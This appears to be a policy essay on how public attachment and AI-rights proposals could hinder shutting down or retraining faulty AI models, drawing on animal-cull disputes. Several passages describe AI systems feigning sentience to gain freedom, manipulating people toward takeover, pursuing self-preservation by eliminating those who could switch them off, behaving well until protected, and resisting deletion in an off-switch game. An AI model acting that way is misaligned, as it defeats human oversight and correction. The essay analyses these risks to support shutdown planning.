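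Under this proposal, a trusted monitoring AI without legal personhood would quickly suspend any AI person that showed published signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Since the suspended system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance could represent it. The board could keep the system suspended, but a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion, so officials would have to justify continuing it at regular intervals.

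Alexander and Simon conclude that an off switch would be at least as feasible under this system as it is without AI rights, but the standard of proof could be a problem. They cite *Addington v. Texas*, in which the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit someone to hospital. If the board applied that standard, officials would have to show that danger was highly probable, while the operator's rule can justify a shutdown when the probability is 1% or 3%. The initial temporary suspension might go ahead, but the board would then have to restart many systems that were too risky to run. A standard based on quarantine law might allow more caution.

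Retraining could be harder still. The right to exist that Alexander and Simon propose might include keeping a single identity. They compare compulsory retraining to court-ordered psychiatric treatment, and want courts to give such retraining the highest level of scrutiny. Since routine correction often means retraining, their system could make it easy to pause a faulty AI but hard to fix it.

They don't think today's language models qualify as persons. They also suggest that a system would qualify only if it had a robust inclination to act morally, so the law would not protect one that was essentially impossible to align with human values. But examiners would have to tell which systems had that inclination, and a dangerous system might behave well until it had legal protection.

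### How user approval could protect faulty models

Suppose a company trains a chatbot partly on users' ratings, and users rate warm, flattering replies highly. Training then makes the next version warmer. Users talk to it for longer and become more attached, which makes it more expensive for the company to change, even if the warmth comes with faults. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having a goal of staying in service.

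Retirement decisions could add to the effect. Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, with *L* at 1,000 and *V* at 10 as before. Nobody would miss the first, so its threshold is 1% and the company withdraws it. Devoted users raise the second's threshold to 3%, so the company keeps it running. After many such decisions, the faulty models still running would mostly be the ones with devoted users.

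GPT-4o fits this pattern in part. Keeman and Keeman's tests found it worse than a newer model at noticing crises. They also report one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. This evidence doesn't prove that training on approval created the attachment, and the feedback could be weak if users also give high ratings to models that correct them. But companies have commercial reasons to build some of the features that make AI seem conscious (Fortune, 2025).

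An AI system with harmful aims could also exploit people's sympathy. Caviola warns that such a system might persuade people that it is sentient to gain freedom and power. In *AI rights will divide us*, he adds that some AI systems might manipulate people into campaigning for AI rights as part of a plan to take over. A chatbot can appeal for sympathy with almost no effort, and it can make the same appeal to millions of users.

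If this became common, pleas would be poor evidence of suffering. The philosopher Bradford Saad describes a "gaming problem" in *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*: both AI systems and their developers will have reasons to fake the signs that people use to detect consciousness. The amount of public opposition to a shutdown would then be a poor guide to whether the system could be harmed.

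Attempts to win sympathy might backfire, because people who suspect a trick may become more willing to switch the system off. Ladak and colleagues also cite research in which apparent emotions made human-like machines seem creepy.

### Should AI systems seem conscious?

Caviola warns that if people wrongly believe AI systems are sentient, they may waste resources on protecting them and obstruct safety measures. He also warns that people may ignore suffering on an enormous scale if they wrongly deny this sentience, since there could be billions of such systems. He expects disagreement to continue, and in *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* he predicts political polarisation and unstable regulation as risks. An operator might therefore face one group that opposes a shutdown and another that demands it.

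Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants companies to avoid the first mistake through design. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI boss warns the illusion of conscious AI could trigger psychosis* quotes his worry that people will believe so strongly that AI is conscious that they will campaign for its rights and even its citizenship. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Suleyman says AI "must not trigger human empathy circuits by claiming it suffers". The neuroscientist Anil Seth agrees with the aim but disputes Suleyman's claim that conscious-seeming AI is inevitable. Seth wrote on X that it is "a design choice".

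Bengio and Eric Elmoznino also recommend building AI that seems and works more like a tool. They fear that people who see AI systems as conscious will give them the goal of self-preservation, and that a sufficiently intelligent system with this goal would try to control or eliminate anyone who might turn it off. They compare the problem to nuclear disarmament, which is hard even though nobody claims that bombs have a right to be maintained.

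Saad supports building more tool-like systems, partly because they would be less likely to be conscious. But he points out that there are many other ways AI can acquire a dangerous drive to survive, so removing the appearance of consciousness would not reduce that danger much by itself. If a system really can suffer, training it never to say so would also hide evidence that people need.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different approach, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "emotional alignment design policy", under which AI systems should prompt emotional reactions that suit their real capacities and moral standing. For example, a system that feels nothing should not beg for its life, and users should not be led to see a system that can suffer as a toy. If this worked, public opposition to correction would be strongest when a system warranted protection.

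The policy requires developers to know a system's moral status, which experts disagree about. To address this, Schwitzgebel also proposes that developers avoid, as far as possible, building systems whose status is radically unclear. Companies that want more capable and more human-like products have little commercial reason to comply.

*Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) takes the disagreement as given and argues that society should manage it through continuing public deliberation. Deliberation could help with routine corrections, where there is time to hear objections, but a faulty system may stay in use while people deliberate.

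### Rights as a route to safety

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that the tension is moderately strong. Developers monitor AI systems, deceive them in tests, alter their values and shut them down, which would raise serious ethical questions if the systems had interests of their own. But Long stresses in *Understand, align, cooperate* that many of the best measures would protect both humans and AI, and that dwelling on conflicts could make people miss these measures.

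Others argue that rights could make AI safer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), propose giving AI systems economic rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, so that they gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) recommends "quasi-rights" to reduce the risk of conflict, if developers keep deploying systems that can threaten or bargain and no one has a credible way to control them.

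Alexander and Simon connect this to the off-switch game. A system is more willing to be switched off when it expects to lose less from it. Suppose a system that resists would lose 20 on average, through the risk of failure and punishment. If shutdown means deletion and the system values its future at 100, it does better by resisting. But complying is better if the law guarantees that the shutdown will be temporary and the system expects to lose only 5 from it.

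Such a guarantee works only if the system has good reason to trust it, so it must be hard for the operator to break. But it would then bind the operator even when there was a good case for deletion. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes furthest, proposing that AI systems have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. A company might then be unable to delete or retrain a faulty system without the system's consent, and even cutting its power could lead to a lawsuit. Rights might therefore make AI systems less likely to resist correction but also give the people defending them more legal means to block it.

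All of this also assumes that AI systems weigh their own survival roughly as they do in the model. A promise of fair treatment may not change what a dangerous system does if it has aims that people can't satisfy without giving up too much, or if it expects to win a conflict outright.

### Keeping the weights

Companies can offer a weaker guarantee without any change in the law. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models and of models in significant internal use. Alexander and Simon cite this promise as proof that suspension need not bankrupt a company.

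Merely storing a retired model does little for users attached to it, as the demands of the GPT-4o campaign showed. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to subscribers after retiring it. The model had "acquired a fan base", according to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*. Continued access gives attached users what they want, but it would defeat the purpose of withdrawing a model because it was dangerous.

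A stored model also leaves some danger, because someone might steal or restart it. Suppose storing the model instead of deleting it cuts the cost of opposition from 20 to 8 but leaves 5% of the danger. Shutting the model down then prevents a loss of 950 instead of 1,000, and the threshold falls from 3% to 1.9%, so the operator can act sooner. But some of the opposition may only be delayed, because campaigners may later ask the company to bring the model back.

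Anthropic has also committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences, though it does not promise to act on those preferences. The interviews could reassure people if a model says it is content to retire, but a recorded wish to keep running could become the strongest argument in a campaign against retiring it.

### A system that does not object

Developers can try to train AI systems to accept correction. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells its models to generally put safety first when their aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Such training could also reduce public opposition to correction.

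People were about 15 times as likely to leave Horstmann and colleagues' robot on when it objected. If opposition followed the same ratio and a pleading system produced an *R* of 20, a silent one would produce an *R* of about 1.3. The operator's threshold would then fall from 3% to 1.1%, almost as low as with no opposition.

The robot experiment suggests that strangers would put up little resistance to shutting down a system that accepts shutdown, but it is much weaker evidence about long-term users. Participants had only just met the robot, whereas GPT-4o's users were attached to the chatbot and relied on it whether or not it pleaded. Expecting equally little resistance for a popular chatbot is therefore probably too optimistic.

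People can also argue for protecting an AI system that has not asked for protection. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people gave robots more moral consideration after reading that the robots could feel. A well-known scientist who said that a compliant model was suffering might have a similar effect.

Some people may object to making AI systems compliant. In *AI rights will divide us*, Caviola predicts that some groups will find it immoral to create AI that only wants to serve, just as they would object to engineering humans to enjoy being slaves. Schwitzgebel, quoted by Alexander and Simon, thinks that designing persons to place little value on their own lives "arguably makes things worse, not better." So training a system to accept correction might calm most of the public but give a few committed opponents a stronger reason to act.

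People would also need to believe that the system's acceptance of shutdown was genuine. Companies could help by publishing how they train models to respond to it, and by letting outsiders test whether the models behave the same way when nothing indicates that they are being watched.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho barred it in 2022 and Utah in 2024. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts 12 states where lawmakers have introduced such bills since 2022. Wisconsin's bill would also have declared that AI systems are not conscious and barred them from marrying.

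Many of these bills were proposed mainly for reasons other than shutdown. The sponsor of Ohio's bill said he wanted to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to *What is a person?*. In Washington, a lawmaker proposed a ban after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, and his bill listed AI alongside the weather. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had copied the same definitions from Utah. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* reports virtually no organised opposition to such bills, which suggests that people who care about AI have little influence yet on state legislatures.

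A ban on personhood would make it much harder for anyone to sue in an AI system's own name. Customers could still leave and engineers could still refuse to work, and the ban is unlikely to change the minds of many people who believe their chatbot has feelings. Lawmakers could also still restrict deletion without granting personhood. Alexander and Simon note that many states protect animals' welfare without treating them as persons, and a legislature could do the same for AI.

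Alexander and Caviola consider the bans premature and want to keep other options open, partly because some scholars think legal status could help hold sophisticated AI systems accountable. A ban also rules out the kind of bargain Salib and Goldstein propose. But a ban gives operators legal certainty now, while nobody knows whether such bargains would work.

In the 2026 AIMS survey, only 31% of Americans with an opinion wanted legal rights for sentient AI, so there is currently little public pressure for the bans to block. The bans would matter more if support grew, but legislatures would then also be most likely to repeal them.

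## Emergency shutdown when part of the public objects

A company can spend months preparing to retire an AI model, but an emergency shutdown has to happen before the damage spreads. The closest real parallels to public resistance against an emergency shutdown order come from animal disease outbreaks, when officials ordered animals killed and campaigners tried to save them.

### Who detects, who decides and who acts

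The developer will often notice a fault first, because it runs the model and can read its logs, but customers, outside researchers or government agencies may see the damage sooner. The developer's executives then decide whether to stop the system, unless a government has the power to overrule them. Engineers carry out the decision.

They can act at three layers, which the AI Policy Institute describes as upstream, midstream and downstream controls.

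| Layer | How to stop the system | Who can do it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Deny access to the specialised chips it needs | Chip suppliers, cloud companies, governments | Possibly other work on those chips |
| The deployed model | Revoke access, restrict the model or stop it | The company running it | Services built on that model |
| Power and networks | Cut off a data centre's electricity or connections | Data-centre owners, utilities, governments | Everything else in the building |

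Acting on the deployed model is usually fastest and does the least damage to others, but it works only while the company controls every copy.

Finding the cause can take longer than stopping the system. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American think tank RAND, participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack. RAND reports that they did not learn until about a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Until then, they could not have known which system to shut down or whether doing so would help.

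If a rogue AI has already spread around the world, the options are much worse. A RAND paper by Vermeer considers three that the United States might try alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, or using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic side effects, possibly including nuclear retaliation. If public opposition delays a company's own shutdown, governments could therefore be left with measures that harm far more people.

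### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to safely halt a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that judges creditworthiness, with a stop button or a similar procedure. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

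The article requires a way to stop the system but sets no threshold of danger for using it. Many chatbots will also fall outside the high-risk category. A separate part of the Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine providers that refuse.

American rules leave more to the company. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, instead required large developers to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. According to the AI Policy Institute, federal proposals in June 2026 still differed on whether government review of the most capable models should be voluntary and whether states should keep their own rules. An American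 official who wanted to stop a popular model would probably have to persuade the company or rely on general emergency powers.

### Phoenix the calf

Vets confirmed an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain on 20 February 2001. By the time it ended in September, more than six million animals had been slaughtered and the public sector had spent over £3 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). From 27 March, officials aimed to kill animals on farms next to infected ones within 48 hours, even if the animals looked healthy. Analyses had shown that farms within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17% chance of becoming infected.

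Under this policy, officials had 15 cattle killed on Philip and Michaela Board's farm in Devon. A white calf survived and spent five days beside her dead mother before anyone found her on 23 April. The Los Angeles Times article *Cute Calf Helps Limit Livestock Slaughter* reports that the family refused to let officials return to kill her. Two days later, her picture was on the front pages of two national newspapers, and protesters flooded Prime Minister Tony Blair's office with calls.

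The government then allowed vets to spare cattle on neighbouring farms if the animals showed no sign of disease and the farm took good precautions. Phoenix lived, and *Sigh of relief over FMD control* (The Western Producer, 2007) reported that she was raising her fourth calf.

An opposition politician said the newspaper pictures had changed the policy. Officials denied this (Driver, 2001, *Relaxation 'to get farmers to help'*). The chief scientist, David King, said the change should persuade farmers to cooperate, and that he believed their resistance had delayed the cull.

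The timing supports King at least in part. On 24 April, the day before the calf made the front pages, the official running operations from Exeter warned that people increasingly saw the policy as unworkable. The National Audit Office found that officials never slaughtered the animals on a seventh of the neighbouring farms they had designated. The calf may have hastened the decision, but many other farmers had already weakened the policy by refusing to comply.

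### Geronimo the alpaca

Helen Macdonald, a veterinary nurse, brought an alpaca named Geronimo from New Zealand to her farm in Gloucestershire. He twice tested positive for bovine tuberculosis, and the government ordered him killed. Macdonald argued that the tests were wrong because earlier injections of tuberculin, a protein from the bacteria, had primed him to test positive. She asked for a third test, but the government refused.

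The dispute over Geronimo the alpaca lasted four years, according to The Independent's *Geronimo the alpaca is killed over TB threat*. In its last stage, a High Court judge reissued a warrant that allowed officials to kill him from 5 August 2021. That's Farming reports that more than 140,000 people signed a petition to save him, and Surge's *Geronimo the alpaca* describes supporters' plans to form a human shield around him.

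On 31 August, officials arrived with around 20 police officers, took Geronimo away and killed him. The warrant was due to expire within days, according to *'Devastated' owner speaks out after 'murder' of Geronimo the alpaca* (Goodwin, 2021). The court cases therefore caused most of the delay, and the final protests added at most 26 days. The government does not appear to have published the cost of the dispute.

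### The ostriches in British Columbia

The ostriches at Universal Ostrich Farms began falling ill in December 2024, soon after wild ducks landed on the property. Some died, but the owners did not report the deaths, and inspectors came only after an anonymous tip. On 31 December, samples from two dead birds tested positive for avian flu. Forty-one minutes later, an inspector ordered the owners to dispose of the whole flock, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025).

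The agency could act this fast because its plan already required killing all the exposed birds after a positive laboratory test for this type of virus. But the order gave the owners until 1 February, and they used the time to ask for an exemption and go to court.

Judges granted a series of stays, orders that pause official action while a case continues. The owners lost in May and again in August, but protesters camped on the farm and members of the Trump administration supported the owners. On 6 November 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal, and marksmen began killing the birds that night, 310 days after the original order.

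Global News' *B.C. ostrich cull cost almost $7 million* puts the public cost at C$6.8 million, including C$3.8 million for police and C$1.4 million for legal work. That is nearly C$22,000 for each of the 314 birds the agency offered compensation for. The agency also paid for extra security after threats against its employees. The Canadian Press' *Ostrich farm sues for loss of dietary pill business* (2026) reports that after the cull, the owners sued the government and police on 30 October 2026.

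| | Phoenix | Geronimo | The ostriches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the order | A nearby farm was infected | Two positive tests | Positive tests from two dead birds |
| Campaign | Family's refusal, front pages, calls to the prime minister | Court cases, petition, protests | Court cases, protest camp, foreign politicians |
| Delay | About 3 days after she was found | About four years | 310 days |
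| Known public cost of the dispute | None published | None published | C$6.8 million |
| Outcome | Spared | Killed | Killed |

These cases are famous because the campaigns were unusually large, so they overstate how much resistance an ordinary cull meets. Surge reports that in the year to March 2021, England killed 28,356 cattle that had tested positive for bovine tuberculosis. Canada has killed more than 17.7 million birds since 2022 to control avian flu, according to *The ostrich saga was for the birds*.

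### Why one animal moved people more than thousands

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to care more about one known individual than about a large group. Phoenix is a clear example because the 15 cattle killed on the same farm, under the same policy, did not make the front pages. She had a picture, an unlikely story of survival and a family to speak for her, and, most importantly, people could still save her.

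Sparing one healthy-looking calf also adds very little to the danger from a national epidemic, so killing her can look pointless even to someone who accepts the wider cull. But thousands of other owners could say the same about their animals, and Britain's exemption soon covered cattle on other farms too.

A name alone is probably not enough to make people object to a shutdown. In the mallet experiment with toy robots, people hesitated no longer over a toy with a name and a personality than over one with a history. The ostriches attracted a large campaign as a flock of more than 300, helped by owners who spoke to journalists and streamed video from the farm.

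The British government could spare Phoenix and still kill most of the animals it thought dangerous. A popular AI model, however, could be both the famous individual and the source of all the danger. Millions of people may know it by one name, and many may have their own history with it, but keeping a faulty model running for everyone would leave all the danger in place.

### What a court stay could cost

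Suppose an AI system has already done *H* dollars of damage when a judge grants a stay, and the total doubles every *k* days. After *n* days, the stay has allowed extra damage of:

**H × (2^(n/k) − 1)**

This assumes that the system is dangerous, that growth would continue at the same rate until the shutdown, and that the shutdown would stop the damage at once. Doubling every week is fast, but it has happened before. The number of farms with confirmed foot-and-mouth disease rose from 219 on 14 March 2001 to 606 on 25 March, doubling about every seven and a half days.

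The next table applies the formula to $1 million of existing damage. The delays come from the animal cases: 3 days for Phoenix, 26 between Geronimo's final warrant and his death, and 62 between the stay for the ostriches' expedited appeal and the judgment.

| Damage doubles every | 3-day delay | 26-day delay | 62-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $0.35 million | $12 million | $463 million |
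| 30 days | $0.07 million | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |
| 90 days | $0.02 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |

So a court that is quick by its own standards can still be far too slow. The formula is also unrealistic over long periods. If damage doubled weekly for 310 days, it would exceed the size of the world economy many times over, so something would have to stop the growth first.

Some dangers don't grow like this. The last confirmed ostrich death from the outbreak was on 15 January 2025, and the remaining worry was that the virus might spread or mutate. If, to use invented figures, each day carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster, delay would cost an average of $10,000 a day, or $3.1 million over 310 days.

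A stay can still be worthwhile, because the warning may be wrong. Let *d* again be the probability of danger, as in the operator's rule, and *W* the loss from deleting a harmless system. If the court will discover the truth by the end of the stay, waiting is better than immediate deletion as long as:

**d × H × (2^(n/k) − 1) < (1 − d) × W**

With a 2% chance of danger, $1 million of existing damage and a $5 million loss from a wrongful deletion, a court could wait up to about 56 days if damage doubled weekly, or 238 days if it doubled monthly. If the chance of danger were 20%, the limit under weekly doubling would fall only to about 31 days. Judges should therefore find out how fast the harm is growing before they spend weeks refining their estimate of the chance of danger.

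### Why sympathy might not matter

In a serious emergency, such as an AI system killing people, most of the public might want the system stopped, and few would worry much about its feelings. Americans' concern for sentient AI has fallen as their fear of AI has grown, and 86% of likely voters want the most powerful systems to have a guaranteed off switch.

The company could also act before anyone had time to object, because it can stop a model on its own servers within minutes. The ostriches were on private land, so officials needed the owners' cooperation or the police. Once the model was stopped, campaigners could only ask for a restart, although that sometimes works, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day.

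Practical problems delayed the slaughter more than public sympathy did in the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. During the first five weeks, it took more than 48 hours to finish the slaughter on over half of the infected farms. The National Audit Office blamed shortages of vets, valuers, slaughtermen and equipment, inspection rules, and the difficulty of gathering large flocks. An AI company that had never practised a shutdown might also lose more time to confusion than to protest.

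### Why it might matter after all

Fear can override sympathy only if people believe the warning, and early warnings are often unclear. At least 57 British farms had been infected by 20 February 2001, but when the government banned the movement of livestock three days later, vets had confirmed disease at only five sites, and many in the industry called the ban premature. One government adviser estimated that a ban on 20 February might have made the epidemic a third to a half smaller, though he based this on an early model.

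Acting quickly also leads to more mistakes that people can see afterwards. When vets had animals killed on suspicion alone, only 16% of the sites with test results tested positive. Some of the negative results may have been wrong, but farmers could reasonably conclude that many healthy animals had died. If a company suspended AI systems on equally weak evidence, most suspensions would look unnecessary in hindsight, and users might trust the next warning less.

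Repeating a test does not always rule out an error. Britain's chief vet said that Geronimo had been tested twice and that the test's chance of a false positive was well below 1%. If the two results were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be less than one in 10,000. But if Macdonald was right that the injections had distorted the results, both tests could have been wrong for the same reason. Two safety tests of an AI model can also share a flaw.

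A delay may make a system look safe. The ostriches' owners tried to show the Federal Court of Appeal that the surviving birds had been healthy since January. The court refused to consider this evidence because its job was to judge the agency's decisions on what was known at the time. An AI system that behaved well for two months during a court case would also win supporters, even if it was dangerous in rare circumstances that had not yet come up.

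People who depend on an AI system have another reason to resist its shutdown, which may be more persuasive than sympathy. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations could argue that a shutdown would put patients at risk. Emergency measures can also hurt bystanders badly. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain, footpath closures kept tourists away, and over 40% of businesses surveyed in Cumbria, Devon and Cornwall reported losses or other harm from the outbreak, according to the Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001*. Companies facing such losses can afford lawyers and have clearer grounds to sue than someone who is fond of a chatbot.

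Published weights create a different problem, because a shutdown then needs the cooperation of everyone who has a copy. If 10,000 people have one and 99.9% of them delete it when a government asks, ten copies remain. The danger from those ten depends on how much computing power their owners have and on whether one copy can do serious harm. But when any one owner can keep the system running alone, even overwhelming public support for a shutdown may not be enough.

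Sympathy is therefore unlikely to stop a company from switching off its own model during an obvious disaster. It could matter much more in an emergency that develops over several weeks, when experts disagree and many people rely on the system.

### Suspend first, delete later

Officials can avoid much of this conflict by stopping the system immediately and deciding later whether to delete it. The Supreme Court of Canada did something similar with the ostriches in September 2025. It temporarily stayed the cull but ordered the inspection agency to keep custody of the birds and the owners not to interfere, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Staying the Ostrich Cull*.

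The arrangement should work better for AI than for ostriches, which could still spread a virus while in custody. A model that isn't running can't do anything, so the only remaining dangers are that someone steals it or restarts it without authorisation.

Suspension also removes one of the main legal arguments for delay. In *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency*, Roussel (2025) granted a stay in June partly because killing the birds would probably have made the appeal pointless. Letting a company suspend a model would not create that problem, because the court could later order a restart.

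Suspending a system still costs something. Suppose a 62-day suspension would cost users $50,000 a day, or $3.1 million. If there is a 2% chance that the system is dangerous and damage would double weekly from $1 million, leaving it on would add an average of $9.3 million in damage, so suspension is clearly better. If damage would double only monthly, leaving it on would add about $64,000 on average, and the company should look for a cheaper precaution, such as restricting the model.

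### Rules agreed in advance

In the ostrich case, the agency could issue the cull order in 41 minutes because it already had a rule for how to respond to a positive test. The courts then had to decide only whether the rule and its application were reasonable, not what the best response to avian flu was. But the rule did not limit how long the courts could take, so the owners were able to delay the cull for ten months.

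A plan for suspending AI models could set a deadline for appeals as well as a threshold for action. Roussel ordered the ostriches' owners and the agency to file their main arguments within three weeks, and the court heard the appeal on 15 July, but it took another five weeks to give its judgment. A court reviewing AI suspensions would need to be much faster if the model stayed on during the case, though it could take longer if the model was off.

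Rules can also be too rigid. Britain's policy of killing animals on neighbouring farms initially left vets in England little discretion, and some vets and scientists complained that it ignored local conditions. Canada's rule allowed exemptions, but only for birds that had been kept separate from the infected ones and met other conditions. An AI shutdown plan could similarly let a hospital keep using a restricted version of a suspended model if engineers had shown beforehand that this version did not share the fault.

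The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry attributed Scotland's faster response to foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 partly to planning, rehearsals, short chains of command and good communication. It also found that the agriculture minister had damaged trust by saying he was "absolutely certain" that the disease was under control when it wasn't. Similarly, if a company dismissed early reports of a fault, users might not believe it when it later announced an emergency.

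### Review after the event

Officials could also act immediately and let an independent body decide afterwards whether they were right. This is the fastest approach, but people will accept it more readily if a mistake can be reversed. Geronimo's death could not be reversed, and Macdonald was still asking the government to explain it three years later, according to Guernsey Press' *Owner of culled alpaca Geronimo demands answers from new Labour Government* (2024). If a review found that an AI system had been wrongly suspended, the company could switch it on again.

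Fair compensation could make a delay harder to justify in court. Canadian law capped payment at C$3,000 per ostrich, while the owners claimed an average price of about C$7,500. Roussel cited this gap when she found that the owners would suffer harm that money could not repair, which is one of the conditions for a stay. If a government or company promised to cover the full losses from a mistaken AI shutdown, businesses would have a weaker case for keeping the system on during a legal challenge. Compensation would be less helpful to people attached to a particular model.
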